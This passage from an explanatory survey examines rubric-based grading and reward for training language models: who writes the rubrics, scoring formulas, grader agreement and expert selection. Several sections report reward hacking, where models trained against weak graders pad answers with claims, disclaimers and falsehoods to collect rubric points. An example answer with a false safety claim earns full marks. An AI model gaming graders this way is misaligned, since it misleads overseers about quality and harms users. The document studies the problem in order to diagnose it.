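The physicians' rubrics had an advantage in this comparison because physicians also wrote the test's criteria, but these rubrics still did no better than machine rubrics made from reference answers. The 1.1-point difference is probably not meaningful, because what looks like the same machine-rubric set-up scored 37.2% in another of the team's experiments.

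Here too, a general checklist did worse than rubrics written for each prompt. Removing the importance labels from machine-written rubrics raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, while keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%. Covering the smaller requirements therefore seems to have been more useful than ranking them precisely, at least with rubrics that a model wrote.

### Why the two results differ

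The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because RubricBench concentrates on cases where the important criterion is hard to think of and the worse answer is attractive. In Gunjal and colleagues' experiment, the grader scored a small model's answers to a broad set of medical prompts. Those answers probably differed in many obvious ways, so a rubric that missed the subtle points could still rank most of them correctly. A single grading error also matters less in a training run, which averages over thousands of answers, than in RubricBench, which counts every wrong choice.

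The other reason is that the best machine-written rubrics contained expert knowledge. If a reference answer warns about the kidneys, the model can copy its +10 criterion almost directly from that warning. When the rubrics were written without reference answers, the score fell from 35.9% to 32.0%, barely above the result for a plain scale with a reference answer. Part of that drop may be due to the model that wrote the rubrics, since rubrics GPT-4o wrote without references led to a score of 34.2% in a similar test. Newer models may do better still.

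Mistakes in a reference answer can also carry over into the rubric. In an example from the medical training data, the reference answer recommends about 150 mEq of sodium bicarbonate over four hours for a patient with severely acidic blood, and the machine-written rubric gives its highest weight to that exact recommendation. If the figure were wrong, training would reward every answer that repeated it.

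Gunjal and colleagues' result therefore suggests that experts don't have to write the rubric. But somebody still has to supply good answers, so developers may need experts for that, and writing a full answer may take an expert as long as writing the criteria.

### Learning criteria from comparisons

Expert knowledge can also enter a rubric through pairwise preferences. *Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li et al., 2026) argues that models write poor rubrics because they describe good answers in general, while a grader needs criteria that separate two similar answers. For example, "mentions the interaction with lisinopril" separates answer A from a much better one, but "is clear and complete" describes both.

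Their method starts with about 36,600 human comparisons from HelpSteer3, the NVIDIA dataset described earlier. For each pair, it has a model propose criteria that distinguish the preferred answer from the rejected one, and collects them in a shared bank. It then learns how much weight to give each criterion and which criteria suit which prompts. Next, it finds pairs that the bank still ranks wrongly or barely ranks correctly, has a model write appealing but worse answers to the same prompts, and adds criteria that catch them. After three rounds, it can pick six criteria for a new prompt without anyone writing a rubric. The name comes from support vector machines, a classical method that also draws the line between two classes using the cases closest to it.

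On RubricBench, the method chose the better answer 82.8% of the time, compared with 83.1% for human rubrics and 59.0% for rubrics written by the same grader. Replacing the question "what tells these apart?" with "what makes a good response?" lowered accuracy to 73.5%, and giving the six criteria equal weights lowered it to 64.3%. Weights seem to matter much more here than in Gunjal and colleagues' study, perhaps because criteria from a shared bank vary more in how well they fit a particular prompt than criteria written for it.

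The near-tie calls for some caution because RubricBench took some of its pairs from HelpSteer3, so the bank partly learned from the same group of raters who had set the right answers. Sun and colleagues removed training examples that overlapped with the test, but the raters' shared taste remained in both the training and test data.

On safety, the method scored 83.8% and human rubrics 92.5%. RubricBench has only about 80 safety pairs, so the gap is seven pairs, which would be weak evidence by itself. But on the safety parts of two other benchmarks, the same grader also scored lower with the method than with no rubric at all (82.8% against 91.4% on one, 72.4% against 83.3% on the other). Comparisons may contain too few examples of rare dangers. And since the HelpSteer3 raters skipped requests for medical advice, a bank learned from their choices may not help much with questions about ibuprofen.

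The learned and human rubrics also made different mistakes. They disagreed on 26.8% of the pairs, and each was right in about half of those. In one case, the learned criteria scored a neat list of suggestions above the polished personal statement the user had asked for. In another, the human rubric scored a long email full of extra details above the short one requested. Both were wrong on only 3.7% of pairs, so a grader that picked the right rubric for each pair could do far better than either. So a machine criterion isn't necessarily bad just because no human wrote the same one. Sun and colleagues didn't test whether their criteria improve a model in training.

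### When a rubric makes grading worse

A mediocre rubric can be worse than none. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested models on 350 difficult pairs of answers from the JudgeBench benchmark. GPT-4o picked the better answer 55.6% of the time without a rubric, but 42.9% of the time with rubrics it had written from the prompt alone. Llama 3.1 405B's accuracy fell from 57.4% to 41.5%.

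In the ibuprofen example, a model that sees only the question might write the criteria "gives clear dosing instructions", "shows sympathy for the user's pain" and "says to take it with food". All three sound reasonable, but answer A meets them all and answer B meets none. Adding a criterion for the kidney risk with the same weight wouldn't help, because answer A would still win by three to one.

Overlapping criteria can do damage as well, because they count the same quality several times. Shen and colleagues treat each criterion as a noisy vote for the better answer and derive an upper limit on the chance that the weighted total is wrong. If all *n* criteria are equally informative and equally weighted, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, their formula implies that together they are worth

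*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent criteria. With no correlation, ten criteria are worth ten. With a correlation of 0.5, ten are worth only 1.8, and no number of them is ever worth more than two. A rubric with five lines about politeness is therefore not much better than a rubric with one, and if those five lines crowd out the kidney risk, it is much worse.

Their remedy starts by showing the rubric writer eight sample answers, which alone raised GPT-4o's accuracy to 66.8%. The program then splits any criterion that more than two of the samples meet, because a criterion that most answers meet doesn't distinguish between them. It drops criteria that overlap and criteria that favour a weak model's answer over a strong model's. With these steps and weights that account for the remaining correlation between criteria, GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 73.3%. Llama 3.1 405B gained less, reaching 64.8%,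 and with sample answers alone it scored slightly lower than without a rubric.

Favouring the stronger model is sensible on average, but it could fail badly in medicine. If the weak model mentioned the kidneys and the strong one wrote an answer like A, the program would discard the most important criterion. The method also didn't work well on RubricBench, where Sun and colleagues' reproduction of it scored 57.6%, slightly below the rubrics their grader wrote unaided.

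### Automatic refinement and expert guidance

*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) has a model draft five rubrics and keep the one that best separates a strong model's answers from a weak model's. The model then writes deliberately bad answers whose faults the rubric might miss. Another model looks for those faults, which become new criteria. Finally, the program removes criteria that favor worse answers or that an evasive answer could satisfy.

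After two rounds, these rubrics came closer than any rival method's to matching how expert rubrics ranked answers from eight models. The average correlation was still only 0.43, where 1 would mean identical rankings. On RubricBench the method scored 59.8%, far below human rubrics. It did better in training, where a small model trained with these rubrics scored 20.5% higher on held-out medical prompts than it had at the start, and 4.5% higher than one trained with Shen and colleagues' method. Tkachenko and colleagues didn't train a model on the physicians' rubrics, so we can't tell from this experiment how much an expert would have added. *RubricArmor* (2026) also found that adversarially refined rubrics work better as rewards, leading on 13 of 15 combinations of model and measure, but it too compared them with other machine-written rubrics.

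Some expert rubrics have faults too. Tkachenko and colleagues left out the chemistry questions in one expert-written benchmark because their criteria were vague or inconsistent about how precise a number had to be. A low correlation with expert rubrics may therefore sometimes be due to flaws in the expert rubrics.

Other projects use experts to guide how the rubric is written. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, asked experts to grade about 100 rewritten search queries and explain their grades. The team distilled the explanations into four criteria, checked the resulting scores against experts' grades, and used them to train a small model that rewrites queries. Without rewriting, the search found the answer in its top three results for 71.9% of questions. Training with a detailed automatic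 reward left this figure at 71.9%, and adding the experts' criteria raised it to 74.0%. The automatic reward already gave partial credit, so the improvement came from what the criteria measured. But the researchers didn't try four criteria written by a model, so we don't know whether the experts were necessary. Using a single rubric for every prompt also makes more sense for rewriting queries, where the task hardly changes, than for medical advice.

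*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) used experts' finished work, rather than their grades, to improve rubrics. The researchers asked a model to write rubrics for sections of scientific papers, and the first versions scored text by models above text by human experts. These rubrics were long lists of claims and results to mention, so they rewarded attempts to summarise the whole paper in a single section. The researchers then repeatedly showed a model where the rubrics had failed and had it revise the instructions for writing them. By the fourth revision, the rubrics scored the experts' text higher. The method assumes that the experts wrote better, which is plausible for published papers but not guaranteed for each passage.

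Lee and colleagues use the most elaborate division of labour. Finance experts write general guidance once on what counts as evidence and how to allocate points. For each new question, one model researches the correct values and drafts the rubric, and a model from a different company reopens every source and recalculates every number. A program rejects drafts that break the experts' rules and calls in a person when the models can't fix them. In-house analysts preferred these rubrics in a blind review. The approach suits finance because correct figures change with every company report, so a rubric written in spring may be wrong by autumn. One careful rubric on ibuprofen and the two blood-pressure medicines could last for years, because the interaction between them won't change in that way.

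Tkachenko and colleagues still advise developers to have experts review every machine-written rubric, which they expect to take far less time than writing one from scratch. The pharmacist would then have to notice that a tidy draft about doses, food and sympathy has no line about the kidneys. Omissions are hard to spot in a rubric for the same reason as in an answer. It would therefore be worth having the pharmacist write down the two or three most important requirements before opening the draft.

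## Rubric application: grading answers and training on the grades

To grade an answer with a rubric, a grader marks each criterion as met or not met, and a formula turns the marks into a score. A pharmacist could do this for a few hundred answers, but training requires far more. In one of the training runs described below, a small model wrote about a million answers to medical questions, and each needed about 26 marks. Developers therefore usually have a model do the grading.

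In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) showed their graders the user's prompt, the answer and the whole rubric, and asked for a short explanation and a yes or no on each criterion. A criterion with several parts counts as met only if the answer covers every part, but a list that begins with "such as" needs only one of its examples. For a penalty, the grader reports whether the fault is present, so an answer without the fault gets a "no".

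Graders can misread negatively worded criteria. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) describes a criterion requiring that an answer ask the user no follow-up questions. Two graders judged that an answer made up entirely of follow-up questions met it. Akyürek and colleagues, whose PRBench rules the pharmacist followed, word their criteria so that the grader always checks whether the answer contains something. The pharmacist's penalty, "gives a dose without mentioning the interaction", still contains a "without", so it is worth testing on a few answers first.

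Developers also differ in how much they show the grader at once. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a grading toolkit, sends each criterion to the grader separately, so that a good impression on one doesn't influence the next grade. When Mahmoud and colleagues tried this on medical answers, agreement with experts changed by less than 1.5 points. *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) leaves out the user's prompt, because a self-contained criterion shouldn't need it. The pharmacist's first criterion would fail there, because it mentions "the user's two medicines" without naming them.

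### From verdicts to a score

A common formula gives credit for the good things an answer contains and for the faults it avoids:

score = (weights of positive criteria met + absolute weights of penalties avoided) / sum of all absolute weights

In the pharmacist's rubric, the absolute weights are 10, 5, 3 and 8, which sum to 26. Answer B names the kidney risk, tells the user to ask a pharmacist first and avoids the penalty, but names no safer painkiller. It scores (10 + 5 + 8) / 26 = 0.88. Answer A meets none of the positive criteria and incurs the penalty, so it scores 0 by the pharmacist's verdicts. A more generous grader might accept "Your doctor can advise you if you're unsure" as advice to ask first, which would give A 5/26 = 0.19.

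A blank answer scores 8/26 = 0.31 because it never recommends a dose, which puts it above answer A under either grader. That order is defensible, since saying nothing is safer than telling this user to take ibuprofen, but it is odd for a blank answer to earn almost a third of the marks.

The main alternative subtracts the penalties incurred from the points earned and divides by the total of the positive weights alone, here 18. Akyürek and colleagues use it for their main scores. A third method groups related criteria and awards the group's weight only if all of them hold. Suppose the kidney risk, the advice to ask first and the penalty form one safety group worth 23 points, and the safer painkiller remains a separate criterion.

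| Answer | Credit for avoided penalties | Penalties subtracted | Safety group, all or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | 0.31 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer A | 0 | −0.44 | 0 |
| "Ask your pharmacist first. Paracetamol may be safer." | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| Answer B | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.88 |

The choice matters for the third answer, which never mentions the kidneys. It rates as middling when the points are added up but as bad when the group is used. A pharmacist could reasonably object that a score of 0.12 is too harsh for advice that would keep the user safe.

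The free points for a blank answer matter less in training than they seem to, because GRPO, the algorithm described earlier, subtracts the average reward of the answers to the same prompt. Any constant added to every answer's reward therefore cancels out, and the first two columns differ only by such a constant and a change of scale. Rounding negative scores up to 0, as Rao and Callison-Burch do for each answer, has a larger effect. Answer A then ties with the blank answer, so training does not favor leaving the answer blank over giving the dangerous dose.

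The formula matters more when developers compare scores across prompts. Akyürek and colleagues credit avoided penalties when they compare performance by category, because in some categories a prompt may have only penalties. With this credit, the score also stays the same if somebody rewrites a penalty as a positive criterion, such as "doesn't give a dose without mentioning the interaction". Under subtraction, the same change would raise answer B's score from 0.83 to 0.88. But scores from different formulas aren't comparable. Mahmoud and colleagues scored one untrained model both ways on HealthBench and got 21% with subtraction and 47% with credit for avoided penalties.

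### Do graders agree on single criteria?

For PRBench, two experts separately graded answers by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 101 legal and financial tasks. Their agreement on individual criteria had a kappa of 0.59. Model graders agreed with the experts about as well, with kappas of 0.61 for GPT-4.1, 0.60 for o4-mini and 0.54 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Akyürek and colleagues chose o4-mini because it was cheaper.

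Agreement was much higher on ProfBench, a test set for which 38 professionals wrote 80 tasks in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting, with 15 to 60 criteria for each. Two more experts in the same field regraded 1,127 combinations of answer and criterion, with a kappa of 0.91. Reviewers had vetted the criteria strictly, marking 41.4% as needing improvement at some stage. Agreement probably also depends on the kind of criterion. When Rao and Callison-Burch had two model graders apply experts' rubrics to reports on AI research, the graders disagreed on 28% of the criteria about critical analysis but on only about 15% of those about listing items or going into depth.

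The two studies also give different impressions of model graders. On ProfBench the best grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a macro-F1 of 79% against the experts' verdicts, which is the average of its F1 for "met" and for "not met". It scored 87% in physics but only 70% in chemistry. In PRBench a macro-F1 of 80% corresponded to a kappa of about 0.60, so ProfBench's graders were probably well short of the experts' 0.91. Because ProfBench's experts nearly always agreed with each other, most of the graders' differences from them are likely to be the graders' mistakes. Where experts often disagree, a grader can match their level of agreement by being about as erratic as they are.

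In other studies, how well graders agree with people depends on the task. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, a small model grader agreed with human graders on 89.3% of 664 criteria (kappa 0.76), but the human graders were two of the paper's authors. In *RubriX*, Paramasivam and Rajkumar (2026) tested three fast graders, two of them built on an 8-billion-parameter model, against the verdicts of practising lawyers. None could reliably rank several answers to the same legal task as the lawyers did. The rank correlation was at most 0.07, which is almost no relationship.

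Graders also differ in strictness. In Rao and Callison-Burch's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave OpenAI's research agent 0.62 and Gemini 3 Flash gave it 0.77 using the same rubrics, though both ranked the three agents in the same order. A developer who changes graders mid-project could mistake a jump in scores for progress. Some graders are also stricter with particular models. On ProfBench, GPT-4.1 nano credited o3's answers 14.5 percentage points less often than the experts did, but Grok 4's answers only 0.7 points less often. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was the grader, its gaps with the experts for three models were within one point of each other.

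In *Agreement Without Alignment*, clarifying the wording of the disputed parts of a rubric made model graders agree more with one another but did not detectably improve their agreement with people. Agreement among model graders is therefore weak evidence that their verdict is right.

### Training against a weak grader

Systematic grading errors don't average out in training the way random ones do, because the model gets rewarded for the answers that trigger them. Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI, a data company, measured how quickly this happens.

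They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts, and a second copy on about 19,800 science prompts. Each prompt had its own machine-written rubric. They ran each experiment once with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger grader, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three still stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the graders' verdicts but did not influence training.

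Every 25 training steps, the researchers searched answers to 300 held-out prompts for criteria that the training grader credited now but hadn't at the previous check. They then calculated the share of these, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. If the grader newly credits ten criteria of equal weight and the whole panel rejects four, the share is 40%. This estimate is cautious because it counts only unanimous rejections.

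| Training grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak grader, the panel judged that almost two thirds of the model's apparent gains were not real. The weak grader's scores kept rising, but the panel's average score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then slipped to 0.36. On HealthBench, which wasn't used in training, the model improved from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200 and then fell to 27.7%, while the model trained with the strong grader finished at 31.6%. In larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the share of rejected credits still climbed by about 25 points.

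The gap between the graders was wider during training than in tests beforehand. In those tests, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 10.3% of criteria in medicine and 19.8% in science, compared with the panel, while GPT-OSS-120B wrongly credited about 5% in both. Against human experts on a separate set of answers, the two graders were only four to six points apart. Over the training runs, GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many incorrect credits as GPT-OSS-120B. A developer who tests a grader only on answers from an untrained model will therefore tend to underestimate the damage a weak grader does in training.

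Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to describe and sort all 53,447 incorrect credits. These credits fell into three kinds, shown here with invented examples from the pharmacist's rubric.

| What the grader does | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a criterion as the whole | 36.0% | "Ibuprofen can harm the kidneys" counts as naming the risk with the user's two medicines |
| Credits something the answer only implies | 34.6% | "Your doctor can advise you if you're unsure" counts as advice to ask before taking any |
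| Accepts something merely related | 29.4% | Naproxen counts as a safer painkiller |

The strong grader made fewer mistakes, but the proportions of each kind were nearly the same for both graders and hardly changed during training. The first kind is partly the rubric writer's responsibility. Splitting a compound criterion into two, as the pharmacist did, makes the grader less likely to award full marks for half the content.

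### When the grader is right and the answer gets worse

The study's second result is more worrying, because better grading doesn't remove it. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the answers of the medical model trained with the strong grader to those of the untrained model on 500 prompts. The same panel members preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they judged with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they judged without it.

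They also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without seeing the rubric.

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The trained model had learned to include more in its answers, which grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800 and contained more claims, including more false ones. The rubrics mainly rewarded inclusion. When the researchers had a model classify almost 13,000 criteria, 90.2% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting. Only 8.6% depended on the answer being correct or leaving something out. During training, the share of inclusion criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the others met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.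 The largest rise was for safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%, although the safety rating went down slightly.

The pharmacist's rubric has the same hole. Take this answer:

> Taking ibuprofen with lisinopril and hydrochlorothiazide can damage your kidneys, so ask your pharmacist before you take any. Paracetamol may be a safer choice. If you do take ibuprofen, a large glass of water with each tablet removes the risk.

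The last sentence is false and undoes the warning. But the answer names the risk, says to ask first, suggests paracetamol, and doesn't give a dose without mentioning the interaction. Graders who apply the rubric correctly therefore give it 26/26 = 1.0, ahead of answer B's 0.88.

Rubrics tend to reward what an answer includes, because a pharmacist can list three things a good answer should say but not every false thing it might say. The design rules also favor this kind of criterion, since they require criteria to be self-contained and "contains no false medical claims" isn't.

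Several things limit what can be concluded from the reversal. Models generated the rubrics and did all the judging. When judging without a rubric, they were instructed to pay special attention to factual correctness and to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. These instructions, though sensible, probably made the reversal larger. The researchers also trained only one model in each set-up, and the link between inclusion criteria and false claims is a correlation.

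Physicians' rubrics may be more balanced than machine-made ones. In HealthBench, 22.5% of the weight is on correctness and on things to leave out. On its prompts, judging with and without the rubric gave the same winner in 58.5% of decided pairs, compared with 27.8% for the machine-made rubrics. The prompts also differed, so who wrote the rubrics may not explain the whole gap.

### Stronger graders and added penalties

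Replacing the weak grader made the decline in overall quality much smaller but did not eliminate it. On the seven-point scale, the decline shrank from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. Even in science, the trained model won only 37.6% of comparisons judged without the rubric.

Experts' verdicts can also improve a grader. Rao and Callison-Burch had Gemini 3 Flash grade chemistry students' exam answers. Giving it five graded examples raised its accuracy from 78.0% to 80.7%. An older and much smaller model trained on human verdicts about the same four exam questions had reached 86.8%. Training on verdicts about specific questions suits a fixed exam better than a chatbot that constantly gets new questions.

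Mahmoud and colleagues found a way to tell when to stop training, before the damage grows. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less probable those answers were for the same model when it was given only the prompt. This gap shrinks as the model absorbs what the rubric rewards. In the runs with the weak grader, it stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked, whereas the training grader's own scores never indicated when to stop. The untrained medical model scored 0.75 with the panel when it could read the rubric. Without the rubric, it never scored above 0.38, even after training with the weak grader. This suggests that much of what it lacked was knowledge of which points to cover, rather than medical knowledge.

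A penalty seems like the natural way to handle the false claim about water. Suppose the pharmacist adds the criterion "makes a false claim about the safety of the combination", with a weight of −10. The absolute weights now total 36, the answer with the false claim drops to 26/36 = 0.72, and answer B rises to 33/36 = 0.92. The answers are ranked correctly again, provided the grader recognises the claim as false.

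*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), the one direct test of such changes, tripled the weight of critical criteria, gave formatting and duplicate criteria no weight, and turned criteria about needless medical tests into small penalties. The trained model did no better on physicians' criteria that were not used in its training (25.3, compared with 26.0 before the changes). But the penalties were only one point each and affected 2.6% of the criteria, so the result is little evidence of how a large penalty for a dangerous falsehood would work.

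### Criteria that must hold together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the problem mostly to adding up points, which lets a model miss the one decision that matters and make up the lost points with easier material. To check this, the researchers edited an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming a rubric item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

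They then trained Qwen3-4B on medical prompts and measured its coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on detailed criteria for each question. Appropriateness is the score on the held-out physicians' criteria, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. With ordinary addition, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Given the prompt "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which was that the referral shouldn't be buried in text.

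The proposed remedy, protocol-level rubrics, uses a model to sort each rubric's criteria into two to five groups before training. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group. Each group also has a failure clause, a condition such as "delays urgent care" that cancels the group's points whatever else the answer contains.

Grouping criteria changes how much meeting each one raises the model's score. When points are simply summed, telling the user to ask a pharmacist always adds 5/26 = 0.19. In the all-or-nothing safety group, it adds 23/26 if the answer meets the group's other criteria and nothing if it doesn't. The advice therefore adds 0.09 on average when the model meets the other criteria in one answer in ten, and 0.80 when it meets them in nine in ten. A stock disclaimer by itself no longer raises the score much. A failure clause such as "suggests that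 the user can safely take the three drugs together" would also cancel the safety points of the answer with the false claim, cutting its score from 1.0 to 3/26 = 0.12.

| Training method | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Criteria added up | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Criteria added up, answers limited to half the length | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, grouped word for word | 34.9 | 33.8 |
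| Protocol-level rubrics | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Protocol-level rubrics without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| One overall score from 1 to 10 after reading the rubric | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Protocol-level rubrics recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 appropriateness points that the smaller model had lost in training, and they also improved coverage. The model still scored 17.3 points lower than before training. With the larger Qwen3-8B, appropriateness was 45.8 instead of 29.5. The rubrics still add up points across groups, so extra material still raises an answer's score.

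The table also suggests that strict grouping isn't essential. Asking the grader to read the same rubric and give one overall score worked just as well in medicine, though less well in science, and it takes no regrouping. Failure clauses contributed about two points, which is within the variation between training runs. Shorter answers barely helped, so length seems to be more a symptom than the cause.

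Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the reversal to what rubrics leave out, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it to how the points combine. Both are probably partly right. Regrouping identical criteria recovered a third of the loss, so missing criteria can't be the whole problem. But however the pharmacist's four criteria are combined, they can't penalise the claim about water unless somebody writes a clause that covers it or lets the grader use its own judgement.

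Judging without a rubric is also unreliable. In medicine, two models compared answers from the untrained model with answers from the model trained on added-up criteria. They chose the untrained model's answers in 66% and 94% of the pairs where they picked a winner. In science, one chose them in 1% of such pairs and the other in 90%. On the physicians' criteria, the grader used for the main results agreed with individual physicians nearly as well as physicians agreed with one another (0.62 and 0.65 on a version of F1), but it did clearly worse on complex answers.

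The study's highest appropriateness score, 66.3 against the untrained model's 54.1, came from training the small model to imitate answers instead of using the rubric as a reward. The answers came from a public collection in which each was the best of six by rubric score. The HealthBench coverage score matched that of protocol-level rubrics. Imitation gives the model no chance to learn to exploit the grader's weaknesses. But scores on multiple-choice exams in medicine and science each fell by more than five points. Because the researchers used existing answers, the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the method from the quality of the examples.

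## Expertise: who can judge, and how experts are chosen and paid

A grader with a well-written rubric may need no special knowledge, but somebody has to know what belongs in the rubric. The pharmacist in the ibuprofen example has three abilities that one person doesn't always have: doing the task (answering the user directly), judging other people's work on it (seeing that answer A is dangerous), and stating the standard behind the judgement (writing down the reason so that somebody else can check for it).

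### Doing, judging and stating

A pairwise vote only requires an expert to judge which of two responses is better. To diagnose an error, the expert must also be able to state enough of the standard to say which line is wrong and why. Supplying a corrected answer requires being able to do the task. Writing a rubric mostly requires being able to state the standard, while applying one can take very little expertise.

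Many experts can do and judge things that they struggle to put into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes an example from neonatal intensive care. Nurses could detect life-threatening infections in babies before blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and identified a range of signs. Some of these hadn't appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. After nurses at another hospital confirmed the findings, the researchers turned them into a training programme.

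Rubric writers could also start from specific cases. If a developer asks what makes a good answer about painkillers, a pharmacist may just say that it should be safe and clear. If the developer asks about the last three answers that worried the pharmacist, drug interactions are more likely to come up. Yoshida and colleagues' method has the same advantage because it drafts criteria from reviewers' comments on real documents.

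In *Rethinking Expertise*, the sociologists Collins and Evans base their classification of expertise on tacit knowledge. The lowest level is what they call beer-mat knowledge. *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009), a set of reading notes, gives the example of knowing the rule for a bishop, which isn't enough to make someone a chess player. The highest level is contributory expertise, the ability to add to a field. Physics World explains that this takes know-how that no text contains and that scientists absorb during their apprenticeship in a research community.

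Interactional expertise falls between the two. People who have it can talk fluently with specialists but don't practise the specialty, according to *Defending Expertise* in Issues in Science and Technology. A journalist who has covered drug safety for years might have it, and could probably compare answers A and B about as well as a pharmacist. AI companies hire journalists as raters, and the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* describes the job as essentially editorial, judging whether text is clear and accurate. Having the journalist write the rubric would be riskier, because the most useful criterion may be something that only comes up at a pharmacy counter.

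Collins and Evans treat the ability to choose between experts as a separate skill, which they call meta-expertise. The National Association of Scholars' *Rethinking Expertise, by Harry Collins and Robert Evans* gives the example of an art critic, who may judge paintings well without being able to paint. A reviewer in American Scientist objects that the classification works when one specialty is clearly relevant but not when several compete. An answer about back pain is a mild case of this, since a pharmacist will look first at the three drugs, while a physiotherapist may care more about the advice on walking. A developer who hires only pharmacists has chosen their standard over the physiotherapists'.

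### When can we trust an expert's intuition?

Kahneman and Klein agreed on two conditions for trusting expert intuition, although Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that it fails and Klein had spent much of his showing that it works. The environment has to be regular enough to offer reliable cues, and the expert needs enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them. Stock picking doesn't meet the first condition, because if public information predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect it. A firefighter in a skyscraper with unexpected structural damage lacks the practice that the second condition requires.

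Feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein mention an early 20th-century physician who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands in between, and so infected the patients himself.

| Task | Are there reliable cues? | Does the expert learn of mistakes? |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a proof | Yes, each step either follows or doesn't | Often quickly, once somebody points out the gap |
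| Diagnosing an illness | Usually, but less so for rare or vague conditions | Sometimes, if tests or the patient's progress settle the matter |
| Judging a legal brief | Partly, since rules and precedents are stable but judges and facts vary | Late, and a good brief can still lose |

The evidence that Kahneman and Klein cite fits this table fairly well. A 1992 review of professions by James Shanteau found real expertise among mathematicians, poor performance among court judges, and both among physicians. The result for judges is only a hint about lawyers, because judging a case is different from judging a brief. *The Patent Lottery* (2026) draws a similar conclusion about patent examiners, who get late and incomplete feedback, and predicts that they will keep disagreeing with each other.

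Kahneman and Klein call mixed results like the physicians' "fractionated expertise" and think they are the norm. A pharmacist may be excellent at judging drug interactions but no better than anyone else at judging whether an answer sounds kind. So it makes sense to split the criteria between raters instead of paying the person with the best credentials for one overall verdict.

The pharmacist's warning about the kidneys doesn't meet the second condition very well. A customer who follows the advice has no injury to report, and one who ignores it may end up in a hospital that never contacts the pharmacy. But both conditions are about intuition, which the pharmacist doesn't need here because the prescribing information lists the interaction. Intuition matters more when an expert says an answer "feels off", as OpenAI's testers did in 2025.

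Rating answers is itself a job with poor feedback, since raters seldom find out whether a vote was right. A developer could partly fix this by mixing in answers with known faults and telling raters afterwards which ones they missed. Asking raters how sure they are is a weaker remedy. Kahneman and Klein report that confidence depends heavily on how coherent the available information is, even if the information is flimsy. Answer A is coherent, so raters could feel sure about a vote for it even if the vote is wrong.

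### Measuring expertise without an answer key

Developers often need to choose raters for work that has no known right answers. Weiss and Shanteau (2003), in *Empirical assessment of expertise*, proposed the Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau (CWS) index for such cases. They argue that an expert must at least tell different cases apart and treat similar ones alike, and they combine the two in a ratio:

CWS = discrimination / inconsistency

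Suppose three raters score three answers for safety from 0 to 10, then score them again a week later. The third answer reads "Ask your pharmacist first. Paracetamol may be safer."

| Rater | Answer A | Answer B | Third answer | Discrimination | Inconsistency | CWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist | 1, 3 | 7, 9 | 4, 6 | 18 | 2 | 9 |
| Crowd rater | 7, 9 | 5, 7 | 6, 8 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Rater who likes long answers | 8, 10 | 4, 6 | 0, 2 | 32 | 2 | 16 |

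The pharmacist's average scores are 2, 8 and 5, which have a mean of 5. The squared distances from that mean are 9, 9 and 0, which add up to 18. Discrimination is this sum multiplied by the number of scores per answer (two) and divided by the number of answers minus one (also two), which leaves 18. Inconsistency is the average variance within each pair of scores, and two scores that differ by 2 have a variance of 2. The pharmacist's index is therefore 18/2 = 9. The crowd rater is just as consistent but hardly separates the answers, and gets a 1, about what random scores would typically produce.

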